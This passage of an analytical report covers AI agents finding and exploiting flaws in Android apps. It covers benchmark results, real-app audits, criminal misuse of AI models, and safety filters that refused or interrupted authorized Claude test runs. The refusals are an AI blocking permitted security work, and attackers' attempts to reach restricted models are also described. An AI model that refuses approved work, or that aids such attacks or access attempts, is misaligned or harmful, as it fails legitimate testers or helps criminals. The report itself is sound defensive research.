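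Access to the source code also seems to have helped the agents exploit a wider range of vulnerabilities at lower cost. Successful runs with source code covered 17 different vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for APK-only runs, and ten were common to both. An APK-only run cost 56% more on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the cost more than doubled, from $11.16 with source code to $24.29 without it. The most extreme case for GPT-5.5 was Home Assistant. When attacking as a malicious app, it spent an average of 81 minutes and $65.80 per attempt on the APK and exploited nothing. With the source code, it spent 25 minutes and $12.37 per attempt and found the location flaw.

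A defender who wants to find as many flaws as possible should therefore give the agent the source code. Not having it may not hinder an attacker who needs only one way in much, beyond adding some expense.

These comparisons are imperfect because the two conditions differ in more than access to the source code. In the source-visible condition, the APK wasn't obfuscated and the agent had unrestricted internet access, while in the APK-only condition Zhang and colleagues restricted the network to stop agents from downloading the source. Either difference could have contributed to the wider range of flaws and the lower cost. In 15 of the 61 successful APK-only runs, the agent tried to look up the app's public source code, but the network restriction blocked every attempt.

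The APK-only results also say little about heavily protected apps, because the test used obfuscation but not packing.

### What changed on the second attempt

Of the 77 configurations that succeeded at least once, 47 succeeded on both attempts and 30 on only one, so an agent that can break into an app often fails on one of two attempts.

Repeating a failed run rarely helped. The second attempt succeeded in only 14 of 187 cases (7%) where the first had failed, compared with 47 of 63 (75%) where the first had succeeded. If every run had the same 24.8% chance of success, 1 − 0.752² = 43% of configurations would succeed at least once in two attempts. The actual figure was 31%, so successes were concentrated in certain configurations.

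The second attempt also tended to find the same flaw. Of the 47 configurations that succeeded twice, Zhang and colleagues could identify the vulnerabilities behind both successes in 44, and the vulnerabilities matched in 42 of those 44. The exploits varied much more. The agreement on vulnerabilities is the closest the published evidence comes to measuring whether an agent's top choice stays the same from run to run, and it suggests that the choice usually does.

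This figure is limited evidence of consistency. It covers only pairs in which both attempts succeeded, so it doesn't show whether agents chose consistently when they failed. Some apps also had only one known flaw that the attacker in question could exploit. Two successes against wallabag from the same position, for instance, would almost have to involve the same vulnerability.

Repeatability varied a lot between apps. Nineteen of the 20 wallabag configurations succeeded twice. In Nextcloud Talk, a messaging and calling app, eight configurations succeeded but only one did so twice, so a single attempt at each would probably have made the app look considerably safer than it is. After a first success, the second attempt succeeded in 20 of 22 cases for remote attackers but only 27 of 41 for malicious apps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing and setup that attacks between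 apps on a phone require. The remote rate is probably also higher because most of the remote successes came from the same two easy flaws.

In a much smaller test, success also varied between runs, even with only one flaw to find. According to Notebookcheck, the security researcher Kasra Rahjerdi built a book-review app whose APK exposed its database credentials, then ran more than 13 models against it. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, finding the flaw in 70% of its runs. That is well above its rates in MobileCybench, as one would expect with a deliberately planted flaw of a familiar kind.

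Trying a different model seems to be a better use of money than repeating a run with the same one. Seven of the 19 vulnerabilities were each exploited by only one of the five agents, and even GLM-5.2, the weakest, exploited one that the others did not. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 13 and 14 on their own, but 17 between them. By contrast, Jafarikhah and colleagues gained almost nothing by combining models for severity ratings.

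### How far the results carry over to other apps

With only 13 apps, the results depend heavily on which ones are included. To estimate the uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 apps at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the APK-only trigger rate each time. The rate for the original set was 28.8%, with a 95% interval of 14.4% to 46.2%. Removing wallabag and openHAB, a smart-home app, lowers the rate to 20.0%.

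Even that interval applies only to similar apps. Zhang and colleagues had to build each app and run its server themselves, which excludes nearly all commercial apps. Open-source apps could be easier targets than commercial apps because many have small teams and no security staff, or harder ones because anyone can inspect their code.

Zhang and colleagues also chose older versions of a handful of apps because those versions contained flaws they wanted to test. The clearest case is ownCloud, a file-storage service, whose server dated from July 2022. GPT-5.6 Sol broke in through a flaw that had been public since November 2023, and it looked up the published advisory during the run. The agent still needed skill to build the exploit, but it didn't have to discover the flaw.

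Memory may have helped the agent in other runs too. All 13 codebases are public and the agent is told the app's name, so it could use what it remembers of the source code even when the APK is obfuscated. It is less likely to have remembered the flaws themselves, because all but one of the 19 exploited vulnerabilities were unreported until Zhang and colleagues found them. Leaving out the four apps with published flaws also raises the APK-only trigger rate slightly, to 30.6%. Familiarity with the code is harder to rule out, and an agent wouldn't have that familiarity with a private company's app.

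There is no human baseline either. Without knowing how many of these apps a professional tester could break into in two hours, it is hard to say whether 53.8% is high or low. A comparison would be especially useful for the 317 ineffective exploits, because human testers also follow leads that go nowhere but may notice sooner.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since Zhang and colleagues ran their tests, but no later MobileCybench scores appear to be public. The best available comparison, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, uses different targets. Working with OpenAI, Irregular tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy,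 compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

One of GPT-6 Astra's discoveries is close to the subject of MobileCybench. The model reverse-engineered the system software of an up-to-date mobile device and found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. GPT-5.6 Sol had not found this kind of flaw in the same test.

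GPT-6 Astra would very likely score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 53.8% on MobileCybench, but probably not two and a half times as high. A gain that large would be impossible in the malicious-app setting, where the maximum is 100%, and some of the 13 apps may have no flaw that an attacker can exploit and a probe can also detect. A higher score also wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better targets and how much from building better exploits.

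## Audits of real apps

In audits of real apps, researchers run an agent on apps that people use, check its findings and report the confirmed ones to the developers. They can calculate precision but not recall, because they have no complete list of each app's vulnerabilities. Published audits also make agents look better than they are, since a team that finds 24 vulnerabilities has more reason to publish than a team that finds none.

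Audits are still useful because the apps they cover weren't built or prepared for a test. Some audits also cover closed-source apps, which MobileCybench had to leave out.

### A2 on 160 published apps

Wang and Zhou collected 169 APKs released between January 2024 and July 2025: 126 from Google Play, 38 from VirusShare (a collection of malware samples), and five from elsewhere. Nine would not install on the emulator, which left 160. Two Gemini 2.5 Pro models looked for flaws, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash merged their reports. Flash also handled the stage that tried to prove the flaws were real, although the paper's introduction describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as planning the attacks.

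A2 reported 136 findings, of which 104 were real. That is a precision of 76%, compared with about 91% on the Ghera apps. In the proving stage, A2 confirmed 60 findings, rejected 29 as false and failed to settle the other 47. The results depend on what an analyst does with those 47:

| Findings the analyst keeps | Number | Real | Precision | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 136 | 104 | 76% | 0 |
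| Only those A2 confirmed | 60 | 57 | 95% | 47 |
| All except those A2 rejected | 107 | 104 | 97% | 0 |

Keeping only the confirmed findings raises precision from 76% to 95%, but it discards 45% of the real flaws that A2 found. Dropping only the rejected findings gives even higher precision and discards no real flaws, because all 29 rejected findings were false and all 47 unsettled ones were real. In this sample, A2's failure to prove a finding was not evidence against it, so unsettled findings belong directly after confirmed ones in a ranking.

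Such a clean split is somewhat suspicious. For this run, Wang and Zhou mention manual review only of the 60 confirmed findings. If A2's own verdicts influenced how they classified the other 76, the last row of the table is too optimistic.

A2's success at proving flaws varied a lot by type:

| Type of flaw | Real findings | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 15 | 12 | 80% |
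| Data exposure | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Communication between components | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| WebView | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Authorization | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Network communication | 23 | 1 | 4% |

The most common real flaws were in network communication, which accounted for 22 of the 47 that A2 couldn't confirm. As on Ghera, the main obstacle was missing equipment that could be added. Excluding network flaws raises the share A2 confirmed from 55% to 69%.

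The result for authorization flaws, where an app lets someone do something they shouldn't be allowed to, may be harder to improve. Wang and Zhou don't explain this result, but the reason may be that the agent has to work out what the app is meant to allow before it can show that the app allows too much.

These figures don't show how many flaws A2 missed. The 160 apps would contain about 133 real flaws if A2 found 78% of them, as it did with the labelled flaws in Ghera, but 260 if it found only 40%. A2 reported 0.85 findings per app, compared with 1.4 on Ghera, even though the average production app had 2.5 times as many lines of code. Some drop is expected because every Ghera app has a planted flaw, but A2 may also miss more flaws in larger apps.

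The sample was also limited. To keep the code short enough for the models to read, Wang and Zhou took only APKs under 5 MB, which they acknowledge may exclude larger and more complex apps. More than a fifth of the sample came from VirusShare, and a security flaw in malware matters much less than one in a banking app. Wang and Zhou don't break down the 104 flaws by where the apps came from.

The A2 paper reports that one confirmed flaw was of medium severity and affected an app with over 10 million installs, but it gives no severity breakdown for the rest. It also doesn't report how many flaws the developers accepted. Zhang and colleagues treat a person's judgement that a finding is real and confirmation by a maintainer or public advisory as separate levels of evidence. A2's 104 flaws have reached only the first level on that scale.

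### Dangerous code that nobody could reach

Wang and Zhou describe one of the false findings. An app had a method that deleted a file at a path built from text supplied by the method's caller. A model flagged this as path traversal, a flaw in which an attacker supplies a path that leads outside the intended folder. It reported that an attacker could delete the app's databases or saved settings.

The model had correctly identified what the method did, but nothing else in the app called it and nothing outside the app could call it, so an attacker could not use it.

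The model judged the code by the damage it could do without establishing whether an attacker could run it, which is a typical way to get a ranking wrong. An agent that ranked its findings by potential damage would probably have put this one near the top, above less damaging flaws that an attacker could exploit. Wang and Zhou don't say how many of the 32 false findings had the same cause.

A2 rejected the finding only in the proving stage, which is by far its most expensive. Wang and Zhou suggest using a call graph earlier, much as MalEval did to discard code that can't run. A call graph shows which methods call which others, and conventional tools can build one without a language model.

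Call graphs may also miss calls made by reflection or from a native library, so a method that looks unreachable may not be. It would be safer for an agent to move such code down the list than to remove it. Tracing calls inwards from the entry points would also help, because the agent would know how an attacker reaches a piece of code before judging how dangerous it is.

### GitHub's audit of Android apps

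GitHub Security Lab has audited Android apps from their source code. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities using our open source AI security* (Stubbings, September 28, 2026) reports the results. The lab used its Taskflow Agent, which GitHub's *Community-powered security with AI* introduced as an open-source framework for security research. A taskflow is a file that splits an audit into small tasks, which a model carries out in order.

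In a March 2026 post about its audits of other software, mostly web applications, GitHub explains the general sequence:

1. The model divides a code repository into components and works out what each one is for.
2. It lists each component's entry points, how untrusted input could reach them, and what users can normally do.
3. It suggests types of vulnerability that each component might have, without checking whether they exist.
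4. It starts again with none of the earlier conversation and checks each suggestion against the code. To report a vulnerability, it has to give the file, the line number and a realistic attack. The prompt also tells it that finding nothing is an acceptable answer.

The lab separates the last two steps because a model asked to find any flaw anywhere tends to invent problems. Treating the suggestions as unreliable alerts from someone else gives the model something specific to disprove.

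Stubbings adapted this sequence to mobile apps. According to Help Net Security, the new steps separate mobile entry points from web and desktop ones and prompt the model to look for flaws involving intents. These include insecure broadcasts and "confused deputy" flaws (where a malicious app gets a more privileged app to act on its behalf), both of which general security prompts tend to miss.

Android apps may be easier to audit than desktop software in one respect. GitHub found that the model had the most trouble with desktop applications, often because it was unclear whether to trust other programs on the computer. An Android app normally shouldn't trust the other apps on the phone, so an exported component without a check is already suspicious.

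The sequence lists entry points but doesn't rank them. The model audits every suggestion, which can take an hour or two for a medium-sized repository, and reviewers then decide which findings matter and put them in order. This reduces the risk that a bad early ranking hides a flaw, but it takes longer.

Help Net Security describes two of the flaws. In OsmAnd, a navigation app with over 10 million downloads, an exported activity let any other app on the phone import malicious settings, which an attacker could use to track the user's routes. In the Wikipedia app, a faulty check on web addresses meant that tapping a malicious link could load an attacker's page inside the app and expose the cookies that keep the user logged in.

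The two flaws began at ordinary entry points, an exported activity and a deep link, which an agent with only the APK could have listed from the manifest. The hard part was noticing that the code behind them trusted input it shouldn't have, and GitHub's agent had a considerable advantage there because it was reading source code.

Source repositories keep the original names and comments, and often include documentation. The taskflow prompts include an instruction to read a component's README file to learn its purpose. An APK normally has no equivalent, so the agent would have to infer the purpose from screen text, the manifest and whatever names survived. In MobileCybench, agents exploited a wider range of flaws when they had the source. GitHub's audit is therefore good evidence that agents can find serious flaws in popular Android apps, but much weaker evidence that they would find the same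 flaws in decompiled code.

### How many findings were worth reporting

Help Net Security doesn't say how many Android findings the lab's reviewers rejected, so it isn't possible to calculate precision from its account. GitHub's March post does give such figures, for audits of more than 40 repositories that used OpenAI's GPT-5 series:

| Stage | Issues |
|---|---|
| Model suggested a possible issue | 1,003 |
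| Model judged it exploitable | 139 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 91 |
| Reviewers could not reproduce it | 20 |
| Reviewers considered it low severity | 52 |
| Reviewers considered it worth reporting | 19 |

Seventy-one of the 91 findings (78%) were real, which is close to A2's 76%, although the two teams used different models on different kinds of software. But only 21% were worth reporting. The reviewers spent most of their effort on real flaws that hardly mattered, including some that an attacker could exploit only if a malicious administrator helped during installation.

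These figures give a rough idea of how much a good ranking could help. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only 19 of the 91 findings. The reviewer would see about four of the 19 worth reporting if the findings were in random order (19 × 19/91), and all 19 if they were ranked perfectly.

GitHub later added a taskflow meant to remove low-severity findings. It flagged about half of them, but also a couple of borderline flaws that the lab had reported. If it removed 26 low-severity findings and two reportable ones, and left the false positives alone, 17 of the remaining 63 findings would be worth reporting. A reviewer with time for 19 findings would come across about five worth reporting instead of four, a small gain. Used this way, the filter also discards the two borderline flaws, whereas a ranking would only move them down.

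GitHub says that none of the 20 false positives were hallucinations. The code was at the reported location, and the reviewers could follow the reasoning. Many of the reports were wrong because something outside the code, such as a protection built into web browsers, prevented the attack. In others, the model overlooked one of the app's several layers of authentication. As with A2's unreachable method, the model read the suspicious code correctly but missed something elsewhere that made it harmless.

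The model rejected 864 of the 1,003 suggestions, and GitHub doesn't report having anyone check those. The lab had worried that its strict instructions would make the model dismiss real flaws. It was reassured when the first few audits found serious ones, but the model could still have dismissed others. If 5% of the rejected suggestions were real, that would be 43 flaws, more than twice as many as the lab reported from this set, though some would be duplicates because the lab audited most repositories more than once.

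GitHub also concludes that language models are particularly good at finding logic flaws, where code works as written but allows something it shouldn't. The counts support this only weakly. The model rated 72 of 439 suggested logic issues as exploitable (16%), compared with 60 of 501 technical ones such as script or command injection (12%). These counts are from before anyone removed duplicates or checked the results. The individual discoveries are more convincing, because conventional tools rarely account for what an ordinary user should be allowed to do. Many Android flaws, including the Home Assistant one, are logic flaws.

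These results probably overstate how many vulnerabilities an agent would find in repositories picked at random, because of how the lab chose its targets. It started with a web application that suited its taskflows. After finding a serious flaw in WooCommerce, an online shop system, it added more shop systems to its list and found similar flaws in them.

Repeated audits of the same code can also disagree. GitHub warns that a second run sometimes gives completely different results, and recommends several runs, possibly with different models. Repeated successes in MobileCybench were more consistent, but the agent submitted only one exploit per run. An audit produces a list of findings, many of them minor. The top-ranked flaw may reappear in each run while most of the list below it changes.

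### Severity errors and human review

The Android audit had the same trouble with severity. According to Help Net Security, Stubbings told the model not to flag low-severity issues, but it kept doing so. It also misjudged the impact of some flaws because it missed a mitigating factor. In one example, an attacker could control data in the phone's external storage, and the model had what looked like a working exploit. But the app prioritized data in its internal storage, so the attacker's data had no effect.

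This mistake is hard to catch by reading because each part of the attack looks right. Running the exploit and checking for its effect, as A2's validator and MobileCybench's probes do, would probably expose it. At GitHub, people do that job, and Help Net Security reports that every Android finding needs a reviewer who knows mobile apps.

Reviewers may have to do substantial work even when the model is right. In Rocket.Chat, a messaging system, the agent reported that an attacker could log in as another user with any password. The researchers found this hard to believe. To test it, they had to write a demonstration and set up the version of Rocket.Chat in which separate services handle different tasks. The flaw was real, but its importance depends on how many organisations run Rocket.Chat that way, and nobody can learn that from the code.

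Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, described the review process in a November 2026 interview, Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. Before the lab reports any finding, a researcher checks that the flaw is real and serious enough to report. The lab generally leaves out lower-severity findings. The researcher includes a demonstration in each report and usually sends the report from a personal account so that the maintainer has someone to ask.

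Stöckli says that maintainers fix 95% of what the lab reports. That figure measures the whole process, including human filtering and researchers' help with fixes, so it shouldn't be read as the agent's precision. In the March figures, 72 of the agent's 91 findings never reached a maintainer.

Stöckli gives a reason to be cautious about correcting bad severity judgements with stricter instructions. Earlier models needed more guidance to do the same task, but with current models, too many instructions can limit the search and make the results worse. The lab now tests prompts against each other and removes any instruction that doesn't improve the results.

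The lab's experience suggests that severity is better handled as a separate task. The model still reported minor issues when told to ignore them during its search, whereas a later step devoted to severity removed about half. But GitHub hasn't published a direct comparison of the two approaches, and the later step benefited from what reviewers had learned from the earlier findings.

Stöckli also notes that language models are good at spotting inconsistencies. If ten similar functions check a user's permission and an eleventh doesn't, the eleventh deserves attention. An agent could use the same comparison to rank the exported components of a decompiled app, since it works even when the names are gone. Neither GitHub nor Wang and Zhou report testing this.

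### A newer audit with almost no false alarms

Stronger models and better checking may already have reduced the number of false findings. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the open-source reverse-engineering tool radare2, describes a batch of 372 vulnerability reports sent in autumn 2026 by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which uses the Mythos model. Every report came with steps to reproduce the flaw, and pancake spotted no false positives.

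This is much better than A2's 76% precision before the proving stage, or even the 95% after it. But this task favored the agent because it had the source code and could compile radare2 with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. When an input triggers such an error, AddressSanitizer logs what went wrong, so false reports are easy to weed out automatically.

Many flaws in Android apps leave no such evidence. When a malicious app changed the location in Home Assistant or the settings in OsmAnd, the app carried on normally because it had accepted a request that it should have refused. To confirm a flaw like that, an agent needs to know what the app is supposed to refuse. Writing this down for MobileCybench took about 30 hours per app. The radare2 result therefore shows how reliable an agent's findings can be with a good automatic check, but not that they would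 be as reliable on a decompiled app without one.

The same audit also shows that a finished audit reveals little about recall. Earlier in 2026, pancake had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, and fixed all the bugs it found. That followed years of conventional testing. Some of the 372 flaws may be in code written since, but many were probably already there, and the earlier results gave no sign of them.

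## Misuse, safeguards and disclosure

Anyone can download a public Android app and decompile it, so a developer, a paid tester and a criminal could all give the same APK to the same agent and get the same ranking of its entry points. A ranking that helps the developer decide what to fix first would also help the criminal decide what to attack first. Security researchers call this kind of capability dual-use.

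Two recent projects show how similar defensive and criminal searches of app code can look. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* describes security investigators who examined 1.8 million apps on Google Play, found hardcoded secrets (passwords or access keys left in an app's code) in most of the AI apps, and published a warning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million APKs, searched them for the same kind of secret, and used the secrets to break into companies. The projects were separate, and the matching totals appear to be a coincidence.

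### Whether the skill favours defenders or attackers

Developers have their own source code, which attackers often lack. In MobileCybench, agents exploited a wider range of vulnerabilities when they had the source code. But the apps tested are all open source, so a real attacker could read the code too. The developers' advantage should be largest for commercial apps with private code, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test on those. Source code may not fully replace the released app. Two of the vulnerabilities turned up only when agents had just the APK, though chance could explain that.

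Developers can also run an agent before they release an app, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. Zhang and colleagues traced most successful exploits to specific vulnerabilities, which allows a rough estimate of how much an early check would help. If the developers of all 13 apps had run GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest agent, and fixed the 14 vulnerabilities it exploited, they would have stopped most of the attacks that the other four agents built. Those agents' exploits matched known vulnerabilities 91 times, and 84 of those matches (92%) were to the same 14.

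However, five of the 19 exploited vulnerabilities would have remained, each in a different app. Agents had exploited ten apps, so half of them would still have had a known exploitable flaw after their developers fixed 74% of the flaws. The other agents might also have exploited the remaining five more often once the easier flaws were gone, because they could submit only one exploit per run. An attacker who needs only one flaw can therefore succeed even against a fairly thorough defender.

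Attackers who don't care which app they break into have an even easier job, because they can search many apps superficially instead of one thoroughly. If one app in 1,000 contained a usable secret, a search of 1.8 million apps would still find 1,800 such apps.

Defenders' biggest advantage is that they can fix a flaw for everyone, but agents speed up finding flaws more than they speed up the rest of the process. When the MobileCybench paper came out, maintainers had patched only seven of the 23 vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues had reported. After maintainers release a patch, users still have to install it.

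Publishing a fix can also help attackers target people who haven't updated. Gross's SiftRank showed how quickly a model can find the function a security update fixed, and two of MobileCybench's agents exploited the old, public flaw in ownCloud. Anthropic says opportunistic attackers commonly race to exploit newly patched flaws. The risk for Android apps depends on how quickly people update them, which none of these studies measured.

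An agent's mistakes are also less of a problem for attackers than for defenders, because an attacker can discard an exploit that doesn't work, while a defender has to investigate a false alarm or risk ignoring a real flaw. Many criminals could afford the model fees, which came to about $56 per successful run in MobileCybench.

This advantage is greatest when the attack runs on a phone, because the attacker can test it on their own device without anyone noticing, whereas a company may notice failed attacks on its server. An exploit that works in MobileCybench may still fail to reach a victim, because the test setup installs the malicious app automatically and grants the ordinary permissions it requests. A real attacker has to persuade someone to do both.

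On this evidence, agents probably help developers who use strong ones before each release and ship fixes quickly. Developers who do neither are probably worse off, because attackers can now search their apps with little effort.

### Evidence of misuse

The best evidence of misuse comes from AI companies, which can see what people ask their models to do. Very little of what they have published concerns mobile apps.

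Anthropic attributes the most relevant case, the search of 1.8 million APKs, to a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. The operator decompiled the apps and searched the code with TruffleHog, a conventional tool for finding secrets. This search and a second one that collected GitHub access tokens supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches linked to the operator.

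This is strong evidence that criminals can profit from decompiling apps in bulk, but weak evidence that AI helped them do it. Anthropic doesn't specify what Claude did in this part of the operation, and doesn't describe a model reading the recovered code or ranking an app's entry points. Claude may have helped write or run the software, but TruffleHog can find secrets without a language model.

AI's role is much clearer in attacks that didn't involve mobile apps. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

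The misuse closest to this report's subject involved network appliances. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents read decompiled firmware, suggested vulnerabilities and tested exploits on the group's own copies of the products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. The group also had agents map organisations' internet-facing systems and compare the entry points with known vulnerabilities. Android bytecode is easier to decompile than native code, so a group with these skills could probably analyse an APK in the same way, but Anthropic doesn't report that this one did.

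Other cases involve phones but not app analysis. A Russian espionage operation used AI to maintain hacking tools that included Android spyware. The operators delivered the spyware to victims' phones, which differs from finding a flaw in an app the victim already uses.

Broader figures have the same limitation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Mobile attacks were a small part of the activity. For example, only seven of the 32 techniques for evading defences came from the catalogue's mobile section.

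Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. The increase suggests misuse is becoming more serious, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so it can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

Google's evidence is older and also mostly about hacking in general. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. APT31, a hacking group based in China, had Google's Gemini model analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific US targets. Google's examples are flaws in servers and web applications. Another China-based group used Gemini to build a tool for auditing code, which is closer to the work agents do on decompiled apps.

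At that time, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed groups gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Models have improved so much since then that this finding is no longer a good guide to what attackers can do.

The weakest evidence comes from security vendors' telemetry, the data their software sends back from customers' apps. ITPro's *Hackers are turning to AI tools to reverse engineer millions of apps* reports that Digital.ai, which sells app protection, found more than 80% of apps were under attack, up nearly 20% on the previous year. ITPro suggests that AI tools could be responsible, but the figures it gives don't show whether any attackers used AI.

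Digital.ai also defines attacks broadly. It counts cases where an app runs on a phone with its built-in restrictions removed, which affected 84% of the Android apps, but some of those phones may belong to hobbyists or security testers. Modified or repackaged code is a more worrying sign. It affected 52% of the Android apps and 23.3% of the iOS apps, though people were modifying apps long before language models could help.

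There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using an AI agent to rank the entry points in a decompiled mobile app and then exploiting one of them. MobileCybench shows that agents can carry out most of these steps, so the lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring. An attacker can analyse an APK in private, so the victim sees only the attack that follows. The company that runs the model may see more, but it has to tell the attacker's requests from those of legitimate testers.

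### Verified access and refusals

Attackers and testers are difficult to tell apart because they ask for many of the same things. Google notes that APT31's requests resembled both a routine security assessment and preparation for an attack. AI companies have responded partly by checking who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give approved users more freedom to use models for security work.

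According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited requests, such as help developing ransomware. Anthropic directs higher-risk requests that could serve defence or attack through its verification programme, so defenders can continue their work.

Zhang and colleagues had approved accounts with both companies, and their agents attacked only copies of the apps that the researchers ran themselves. Anthropic's safety filters still interrupted many of the Claude runs. The table shows how many of the runs with a saved transcript had at least one refusal.

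| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious app, APK-only | 9 of 26 (35%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Malicious app, source-visible | 12 of 26 (46%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |
| Remote attacker, APK-only | 1 of 23 (4%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Remote attacker, source-visible | 2 of 21 (10%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| All | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 42 of 99 (42.4%) |

Zhang and colleagues rarely saw refusals when Opus 4.8 acted as a remote attacker, but with Opus 5 they saw them about equally often in every setting. They saw none in the runs with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.2. They searched the transcripts for typical refusal wording, so they could have missed cases where a model gave up without using it. They also had no transcript for 29 of the 500 runs.

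The refusals probably lowered the Claude agents' scores. In 51 of the 66 affected runs, the transcript ended with the refusal. Eleven of the 66 (17%) still produced a successful exploit, compared with 38 of the 134 Claude runs with no recorded refusal (28%). Opus 5 succeeded in 33% of its runs without a recorded refusal, compared with 29% of all runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might have matched or beaten GPT-5.6 Sol without the filter. But the interrupted runs may have differed from the others in ways that affected their chances of success, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate scores without the filter.

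A legitimate tester whose run is interrupted by a refusal still pays for the work done before it and may get nothing usable. A tester who checks only the final result could also mistake an interrupted run for one that found no flaws, and conclude that the app is safer than it is. MobileCybench scores both kinds of run as zero.

People without approved accounts probably lose more to refusals, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be more common under the default rules, although they didn't test this. Volunteers who maintain small open-source apps may be the least likely to apply for approval, yet they are among those who could benefit most from a cheap audit. These refusal figures all come from a task that required a working exploit, and there appear to be no published refusal rates for ranking entry points alone.

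The benefits of safeguards are harder to measure because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber operations that used its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against harmful cyber work than the models the attackers used. That is encouraging, but it covers only activity Anthropic detected.

A company's safeguards also cover only the models it controls. They couldn't have stopped the criminal from running TruffleHog on 1.8 million apps. No verification programme applied to the MobileCybench runs of GLM-5.2, an open model, but it was the weakest of the five agents. Restrictions on the strongest models can therefore keep some capability from attackers, but the amount will shrink as open models improve.

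Verification programmes also have to protect the access they grant. Anthropic says criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

App developers can also help prevent AI misuse by removing AI access keys from their apps before release. Anthropic describes attackers searching published mobile apps for these keys, which they can sell or use to run their own work at the owner's expense.

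### What researchers publish and withhold

Researchers who publish the vulnerabilities they find face a dual-use problem. Others need enough detail to check the work, but too much detail may help someone attack an app that its developers haven't fixed.

Zhang and colleagues reported all 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities to the maintainers. Six now have public CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known flaws, and one earned a bounty of $567. Some may duplicate other people's private reports, so the researchers don't claim to have found each one first.

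The researchers released the software for running the tests, the 13 app environments and all 495 probes. For five vulnerabilities, all already public, they also released the vulnerable and patched versions of the apps. They withheld the agents' exploits and logs. They also withheld the app versions for the other 19 vulnerabilities, but plan to release them as fixes become available.

Releasing the tests lets other researchers repeat the work and try newer models. Maintainers can also use the probes to check their own apps. However, someone could use the same environments to improve an agent intended for real attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they followed the example of two earlier benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, in deciding to publish.

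The choice of what to withhold seems sensible, since an attacker could use a working exploit more directly than the rest of the material. But it also limits research, because researchers might learn from the logs how often agents failed by choosing a poor target.

A ranked list of the weakest entry points in a named app could save an attacker a lot of work, even without an exploit. Researchers who want to publish such lists to show how well their agents perform may therefore need to wait for fixes first, as they would with an exploit.

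No comparable record exists for the flaws A2 found in published apps. A count of fixes would be useful, since finding a flaw makes users safer only if the developer fixes it.

### More reports than maintainers can review

Checking each finding by hand before reporting it, as GitHub does, takes time, and many people who report vulnerabilities don't do it. Zhang and colleagues cite several signs from 2026 that the organisations receiving the reports are struggling:

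- Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies, said in March that its queues of reports awaiting review had grown by 334% in three weeks. It introduced rules for AI-written submissions.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, stopped accepting submissions on March 27.
- Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, suspended its paid bounties on April 22.
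- HackerOne said in May that the number of reports had more than doubled since February.

These figures don't show how many of the extra reports were wrong. Some of the increase may come from agents finding real flaws, as in the radare2 audit, and valid reports take time to review too. Better accuracy alone won't solve the problem, because a maintainer with hundreds of valid reports still has to decide which to fix first.

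Suspending payments should discourage people from sending many careless reports, but it also removes a reason to send good ones. Nextcloud could lose reports of real flaws that AI agents can help find. Four of the five agents in MobileCybench exploited the same real flaw in Nextcloud Talk, and the maintainer later disclosed it publicly.

Duplicate reports will likely become a growing part of the burden. Agents in MobileCybench often exploited the same few flaws, so people who run popular agents on the same app will often find the same flaws. Each person's report may describe a flaw differently, which makes duplicates harder to spot by reading.

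Zhang and colleagues propose sorting reports by running their exploits against probes, which could help here because it can also identify duplicates. Once the maintainer has fixed the flaw in one report, they can replay the other reports' exploits against the fixed version. Any that stop working probably relied on the same flaw.

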